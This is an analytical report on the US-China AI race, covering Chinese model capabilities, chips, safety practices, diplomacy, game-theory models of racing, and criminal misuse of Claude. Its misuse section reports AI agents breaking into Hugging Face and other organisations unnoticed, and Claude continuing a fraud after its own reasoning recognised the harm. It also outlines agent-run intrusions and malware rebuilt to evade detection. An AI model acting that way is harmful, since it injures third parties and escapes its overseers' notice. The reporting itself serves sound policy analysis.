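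Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14. By the company's own figures, reported in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the model was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and verifying software flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on one benchmark) but much worse at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the firm's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

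Anthropic's researchers considered GLM-5.3 a bigger advance than Barry did. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks by itself, as could Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 had reached only the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but uses it less reliably.

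All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. OpenAI was already testing Astra a week before GLM-5.3 came out, and Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 that month. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, their lead in development is longer than their lead in release. But Chinese companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

Comparing a rival's model with older frontier models doesn't show how long the rival will need to match today's best one. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 soon repeated part of that jump. A reasonable estimate of the lead on difficult work is four to eight months. That leaves room for a delay of weeks or a few months, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

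### The shortage of chips

China's greatest disadvantage is compute. Anthropic forecasts that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, figures it took from an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps. The percentages compare total processing performance, a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Huawei's output could still grow while its share falls, if Nvidia's grows faster.

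The comparison covers two companies rather than two countries, and leaves out China's other chipmakers, all the American chips that Chinese companies own or rent, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also covers only new production, while companies train models on chips they have collected over several years.

Anthropic's elevenfold estimate, which assumes tighter export controls, is more relevant because it compares all the compute available to each country's AI sector.

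Huawei can't catch up quickly because Chinese chipmakers lack extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits, and can't produce large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Executives at top Chinese labs say scarce compute is one of their main constraints and blame the export controls. They have a reason to stress the shortage because they want more chips, while Chinese officials who call the controls futile have a reason to play it down.

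The rule of thumb is that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, so China's 25-fold shortage should put it 17 to 34 months behind. Even at its largest, the measured gap is less than half that. Either compute matters less than the rule implies, or Chinese labs have found ways around the shortage.

### Copying and evasion

Distilling a stronger model spares a lab much of the trial and error. But the lab has to wait until it can use that model, and its own model learns only what appears in the stronger model's answers. Distillation therefore helps a lab follow closely but does little to help it take the lead.

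American officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security calls the accusation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, which left very little time to collect outputs, train on them and prepare a release.

Moonshot could still have copied older models. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking. This is plausible because American models refuse many hacking requests, so a company copying them would collect few useful answers. GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

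Smuggled and rented chips also let Chinese labs run more experiments, some of which lead to more efficient training methods that make every chip more useful. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds in this way, particularly as AI models take over more of the research.

Closing both routes, as Anthropic wants, would probably lengthen the American lead, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The company itself says Chinese labs have world-class talent, and neither export controls nor blocked accounts would stop their researchers from finding better methods of their own.

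### What Chinese companies hold back

Under Chinese rules, the internet regulator already screens models for forbidden speech before public release. Since the government can delay a model for political reasons, it could also delay one that is too good at hacking.

China's rules may soon cover more than release. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI. In September, Beijing added loss of control to its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document.

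Chinese labs have rarely published safety work. None of the 13 leading Chinese labs in Anthropic's count had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6% (about 31) came with a safety report from the developer. But a figure for such a long period obscures recent changes. Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside tests of the most serious risks. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro.

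Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Z.ai gave up little by waiting. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts its temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. After the two weeks, anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues found its safeguards easy to bypass.

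Some Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models closed. Anthropic noticed this in May, and Alibaba has since withheld the weights of the more powerful version of its latest flagship. But the change is far from complete, as Moonshot published the weights of K3 in July and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 in August. The motive may be commercial as well as safety-related, because investors worry about how open models will make money. Whatever the reason, American limits on release would delay attackers longer if they had no free Chinese substitute.

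These steps make it hard to argue that Chinese companies don't care about safety. But they all concern testing or release, and none required a company to train its next model more slowly.

### The September agreement and the November talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these discussions "candid, in-depth and constructive". A few days later, President Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

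The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The Trump administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the talks to machines far more capable than people. NIST has also started to call CAISI "CAISSI". China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording (*Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The leaders differed more on substance. Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

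On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He also wanted a channel for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. A week later the talks had not started. The two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

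Trump and Xi discussed AI that month at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. China gave the subject one line in its official account, saying the countries should communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent added that the leaders didn't want AI to act autonomously in major military actions. Thorbecke, who had hoped for more, mentions no separate session of the dialogue, no shared tests and no sign that the incident channel was working.

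Even a simple communication channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But a company can't warn anyone about a break-in it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face break-in only afterwards, and Just Security reports that Anthropic was similarly late to discover that its models had attacked three organisations.

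### Pausing alone and pausing together

There is good evidence that China wouldn't pause alone. Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and Chinese companies released a series of strong models in 2026. China is also already behind, and would fall further behind if it paused. This supports the argument that the United States can't safely pause for long by itself.

The evidence is much weaker on whether China would refuse a pause that both sides could verify. Xi's remarks and the new safety framework suggest that Beijing takes loss of control seriously. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said that AI systems able to improve themselves would require international cooperation so that "all the world" is safe. But such statements are easy to make, and neither Xi nor Tang offered to stop anything.

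Scepticism about a pause is also easy to find in China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) linked Anthropic's June proposal to its coming share sale. It says that a pause would need both the United States and China, and that compliance probably could not be verified. Companies can train models secretly in private data centres, there is no agreed standard or independent body for inspections, and American companies increasingly supply classified military networks. Models also change so fast that several new generations might appear before negotiators finished a treaty.

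Secret training is a serious problem. Fudan also objects that thousands of start-ups and university laboratories would escape a pause, but this objection is much weaker because very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. China's shortage of chips should also make large training runs there easier to find, though inspectors would still have to look abroad, where Chinese companies rent chips.

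The terms of an agreement would matter as much as the inspections. If both countries froze development immediately, China would be stuck several months behind, and Beijing would have good reason to refuse. If they instead agreed on a maximum level of capability, China could catch up while American companies waited, and Washington would dislike losing its lead. A compromise might let Chinese companies continue up to an agreed level while inspectors confirmed that neither side went beyond it. The United States would then give up most of its lead below that level in exchange for a limit on the most dangerous systems.

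China's refusal to stop alone is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to such an offer. The United States won't stop alone either, and the Trump administration did not officially support Anthropic's June proposal.

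## What game theory and experiments say about racing

A country that refuses to stop alone might keep an agreement to stop together with its rival, or it might agree and then cheat. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as two different games. How much a country fears a catastrophe largely determines which game it is playing.

### Two versions of the same choice

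Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs as they think supporters of racing see them. Each pair of numbers lists the country's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Promises do little to prevent this prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

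Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence looks more like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country still does better to race if its rival races, but it now does better to hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and a hunter who doubts the others leaves to catch a hare. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both countries hold back, and in the other, both race.

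A country in a stag hunt needs some confidence, but not certainty, that its rival will hold back. If it puts the probability of that at q, holding back has an expected payoff of 10q and racing has one of 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement, but this works only if both governments think a race would be disastrous.

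### Which beliefs change the game

Adding a possible catastrophe turns the first table into a stag hunt. Suppose that if either country races, a disaster happens with probability p and lowers each country's payoff by 20. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 4 − 20p, which is less than 3 once p is above 5%. Above that threshold, holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because holding back would not remove the danger the rival has already created.

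This changes if a second racer makes the disaster more likely. If it adds more than 10 percentage points to the risk, a country that joins the race loses more than the 2 it gains, and each country should hold back regardless of what the other does. So both the danger from one racer and the danger the second one adds matter. Two people who agree that superintelligence is very dangerous may still disagree about racing because one thinks China will create most of the danger anyway.

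Katzke and Futerman show how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. Building is then the less risky choice. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse the decision.

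Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two payoffs in the first table. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the extra danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring lasting dominance. They then say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant. With their numbers, racing does equally well against a rival that holds back and better against one that races, so a cautious country would still race. The game becomes a stag hunt only if the payoff for racing alone falls a little further. A further reduction is plausible, since they mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory but leave this out of their numbers.

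A more detailed model comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two countries choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which is faster but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. The authors measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

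- If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

The results differ when one country is ahead. A leader that would win 88% of the time if both countries paused would win 62% of the time if it paused and its rival raced. It is still willing to pause alone once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. In this model, China, as the laggard, would need to fear catastrophe considerably more than the United States would before it stopped racing.

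Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is growing, so an agreement is becoming more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. That is good evidence about researchers and the public, but not about President Trump, who would have to sign the agreement. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence.

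### Trading safety for speed

Countries and companies often decide how many precautions to skip, but they rarely face a simple choice between racing and stopping. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the decision about precautions, and many later authors started from its model.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster. A team that cuts its safety level from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.1 to its score, but if it wins, the chance of disaster is 20% instead of 10%.

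A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

The authors solve the model for three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

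| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples more teams make it more dangerous. The danger also depends on μ, which represents how much skill matters. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway, so skipping precautions gains little, but when μ is close to 0, the teams take no precautions at all.

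More surprisingly, making every team's capability public can increase the danger. A leader that knows it is far ahead of the second team can be careful. But if the gap is only 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't take extra risk only in close races, because it has to choose one safety level for every case. In most cases a small cut wouldn't change the winner, so the team has less reason to make one.

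By this logic, accurate measurements of a small gap between American and Chinese models could make both sides less careful. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information. The model also assumes that teams choose only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. This assumption matters because a company that can see its rival speeding up may be able to deter it from doing so.

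### When companies would hold back by themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and respond to each other's choices. It examines when they would pace development without a law requiring them to.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for things like alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a steady speed g. No disaster can happen while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company paces by moving at speed g, so its capability rises as fast as the threshold.

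A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. To illustrate with invented numbers, let α be 0.5, β be 0.3 and g be 0.5, and let the companies discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. The hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is above the threshold, and both companies start at the threshold.

If both race, each company's profits grow at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year. If both pace, they move at half the speed and profits grow at 0.1. To value a steadily growing stream of profits that starts at 1 a year, divide 1 by the discount rate, minus the growth rate, plus the hazard:

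- Joint pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5.
- Joint racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ).

Racing is also worth 5 when λ is 0.1. When λ is higher, both companies would earn more by pacing. The general formula for this threshold is (1 − g)(α − β), which here is (1 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

But this only shows which outcome the companies prefer, and they may not be able to reach it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore work out which behaviour is an equilibrium and find two cutoffs. The lower is the same 0.1, and the upper is (1 − g)α, or 0.25.

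| Hazard a year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

The cutoffs differ because a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each loses some growth from its own capability but suffers less from its rival's, so its profits grow 0.1 a year more slowly. A company that slows down alone gives up 0.25 a year while its rival keeps advancing. At a hazard of 0.15, avoiding the danger is worth giving up 0.1 a year but not 0.25. As in the stag hunt, both companies would prefer to pace, but both will race if each expects the other to.

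When the hazard isn't constant, for example because it rises as capability moves further beyond safety, the two cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

In this model, racing is the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.09, even though it brings a 59% chance of disaster within ten years. Companies accept that risk because a disaster costs them only their future profits, and racing makes those profits grow faster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to everyone else. That is a good argument for making companies pay for that harm, to the extent that a law can.

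Faster safety research helps too. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.10, because a company that matches the pace of safety research would hardly have to slow down.

But companies can start slowing down too late. If capability is already far beyond the threshold, they have to stop completely while safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched companies will wait only about a year. If the safety work would take longer, they prefer to keep racing. A voluntary agreement to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for therefore looks much more realistic if it comes early. Later, a delay of that length would probably require a law.

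### Why hidden models make restraint harder

The analysis so far assumes that the companies can see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh account for unreleased models by adding a delay between building a capability and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it.

Two companies can enforce pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other does. The threat is weaker when cheating takes longer to discover. With g at 0.5, a company that cheats for a year before being caught gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Its rival can then race too, but can't take the lead back.

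In the worked example, no equilibrium sustains pacing when the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.1, however short the delay. At a hazard of 0.11, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to about four months, and at 0.15 with a delay of up to 1.8 years. At 0.25 or above, the danger is great enough to sustain pacing at any delay.

This is a problem for people who want to restrict release while development continues. The longer a company keeps its best model to itself, the longer its rivals are left wondering whether it is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, like those Amodei wants, could solve this by reporting on progress before release, which would make it safer for a rival to slow down.

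This result differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice*, where information makes things worse, because teams can use the information differently in the two models. In the older model, a team that learns its rival is close behind can only cut its own precautions. In the newer one, a team can see that its rival has sped up and respond, which gives the rival a reason not to speed up. Reporting is therefore most useful when companies have already agreed on a pace. Without an agreement, reporting that the gap is narrow might make everyone hurry.

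Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a hidden model can endanger people before its release. If hidden models can also cause disasters, companies have an extra reason to hold back, but outsiders have less time to notice when a company hasn't held back.

### What people did in an experimental race

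Real people may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

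Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of a setback, in which the winner could lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose it every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people facing a maximum risk of 90% would play more safely than people facing 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured separately, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. The 10% group, which they added later, behaved differently from the other two. It seems to have taken more risks, although the paper's text and one of its captions give opposite directions for the difference.

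The design may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize. The chance of a setback would be only 10%, even in the 90% group, so a little risk was worth taking for almost everyone.

The other player's last move did matter. In the main analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just done so. But that may be because some pairs contained two reckless people. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

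The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people copy a rival's risks, but only weak evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes them reckless. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern seemed to reverse after a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

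The findings about rivals also came from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before policymakers rely on the findings. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. A setback hurt only the player who had it, so participants never faced the central problem in the AI race, which is that one company's mistake could ruin everyone.

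### Where the pressure to race comes from

Companies might race because they are impatient, because others bear most of the danger, or because they want to beat their competitors. These causes call for different remedies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the size of each cause.

Gan models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. The danger grows with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the future value of all three.

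When the companies race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and the takeoff lasts 18 months. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the takeoff would last 69 months.

Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. A company that races wants a reduction of about 8.3% in accumulated hazard, which has three parts:

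- Simple impatience accounts for 0.25%.
- Another 0.5% arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
- The remaining 7.5% comes from the contest for commercial leadership, since a company that slows down is less likely to win.

Under the common rule, the companies would accept the delay for just 0.25%, because they would count all of the danger and one of them would win the prize at any speed.

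The contest's effect on the chance of catastrophe is harder to isolate, because the contest and the companies' failure to count all the danger they create reinforce each other. The contest's share of the risk therefore depends on which cause is removed first. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing and about 6% under the common rule. Removing only the contest lowers it to 12%, which is 91% of the possible improvement. If the companies first start counting all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards provides only the remaining 39% of the improvement. Gan reports both orders and their average, for the main case and for one with a lower starting risk.

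| | Main case | Lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the difference, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

These figures show how strong competition would have to be to cause such a fast race, but they don't measure how strong it is. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. Impatience and the hazard externality explain very little of that share, so the contest has to explain the rest.

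The comparisons between policies are more useful, though they depend on the same assumptions. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three companies. The risk from racing is 53% with two companies instead of three, and 81% with four or five.

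The common rule leaves just 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is close to a complete stop. Gan does not count the revenue from customers in the meantime or the benefits those customers would lose. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year is much closer to what Amodei has proposed, but it would only reduce the risk of catastrophe to 47%.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan finds that it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster. If companies put more effort into safety, they would use some of the extra protection to race harder. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75%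 to about 54%.

In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the companies as much as the common rule would. If each company published every discovery about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals would also get the discoveries, and the model leaves out attackers who might misuse them.

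### What the models leave out

The models assume that each player wants something simple, usually profit or national power. Real governments are less consistent. Roussel and colleagues note that a president facing an election may prefer a quick success to a safer result ten years later. The two countries may not even be playing the same game. Rendall and colleagues suspect that China isn't racing towards superintelligence, and if they are right, neither payoff table describes its choice.

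Most of the models have two players, which makes trust look easier than it is. Suppose a country needs all its rivals to hold back, and thinks each has a 90% chance of doing so. If it has five rivals who decide independently, it can be only 59% confident that all of them will hold back. The contests also overlap, so a company might trust the US government to reach an agreement with China and still fear a domestic competitor.

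Verification also gets little attention. Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone learns a rival's exact capability once the delay is over, but even good testers disagree about how far behind Chinese models are. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove a country is complying may also help the inspectors attack it. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because the data centres are enormous and countries could keep them separate from military computers. They concede that managing it would become harder if companies learned to train such models on less hardware or across many smaller sites.

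Perhaps the most serious omission is that governments may disagree about the danger. In the first payoff table, a catastrophe costs each country 20. If Washington thinks a single racer creates a 2% chance of catastrophe, it will race whatever Beijing does. If Beijing thinks the chance is 10%, it would prefer that both countries stop. But it can see that Washington will race, so it does best to race as well. A government that fears a catastrophe therefore has to convince its rival of the danger before an offer to stop together can work.

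## Misuse of released models and what testing can detect

Governments that disagree about the dangers of future AI can still look at how people misuse current models. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, because they can see what customers do with the models they host. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they show how serious misuse has become but not how common it is.

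An earlier Anthropic report gives a broader count. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Neither report includes people Anthropic failed to catch.

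### Hacking, fraud and influence campaigns

These are some of the largest operations in the September report:

| Who | What they did with Claude's help | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Spied on governments and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | More than 20 target organisations; over 300,000 identity records from one North African agency |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective | Stole data and demanded payment | Over a terabyte from one company; data on about 200 business customers of another |
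| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Spied on companies and governments | About 50 target organisations |
| French-speaking activist | Attacked political parties, media and think tanks | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Chinese app studio | Ran dating apps with AI personas posing as people | At least 25,000 users in two weeks |
| French advertising agency | Ran about 70 fake news sites for clients | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages |

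The figures measure what attackers accessed or stole, not how much money their victims lost. Some claims come from the criminals themselves, such as their boast that they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes.

*Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then used it again within hours of a failed test firing to work out what had gone wrong.

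The dating apps show how fraud can look like ordinary use. More than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, alongside a smaller number of real people who handled video calls. Claude's instructions looked like those for a normal role-playing app, so no single conversation revealed the deception. In a few conversations Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it continued anyway.

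OpenAI has found similar schemes. In February it banned romance scammers and people posing as law firms and American officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). It also banned accounts behind a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that people running such schemes usually combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts.

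Influence campaigns have been less effective than their output suggests. Anthropic rates them on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond where it started. The network of fake news sites reached only level two, because few real people engaged with it. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached level four, but it had a radio station that broadcast its material every day.

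OpenAI continues to find new covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged an influencer to criticise the United States. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-styled expert institute. AI makes propaganda much cheaper to write, but propagandists still have to find an audience.

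### What the models added

None of the hacking operations in the September report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, as attackers did before AI. Claude mainly did work that would otherwise have needed a team.

One ShinyHunters affiliate took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The Russian group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products recognised it, which makes the standard defence of recognising known malware much less useful.

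These methods have spread quickly. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group running largely automated attacks. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), treated this as a fundamental shift. Within a year, criminals and a lone activist were using much the same methods.

It is harder to say how much of the harm would have happened without Claude, because nobody can observe the same attackers working without it. Anthropic's claim that AI replaced a skilled team is most convincing for the activist, who built a searchable database of tens of millions of stolen records alone, and less convincing for Russian intelligence, which already had skilled teams. Anthropic also says that a human directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

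The effect of one more release is smaller still, because attackers can switch models. Several groups ran free, publicly available software that organises AI agents into an attack team and is useful with any capable model.

Every hacking case involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the stronger Mythos and Fable. This fits the view that restricted access and stronger safeguards work, although attackers have also had less time to misuse the newer models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to get a better model, but he failed to reach the unreleased version of Claude he was after.

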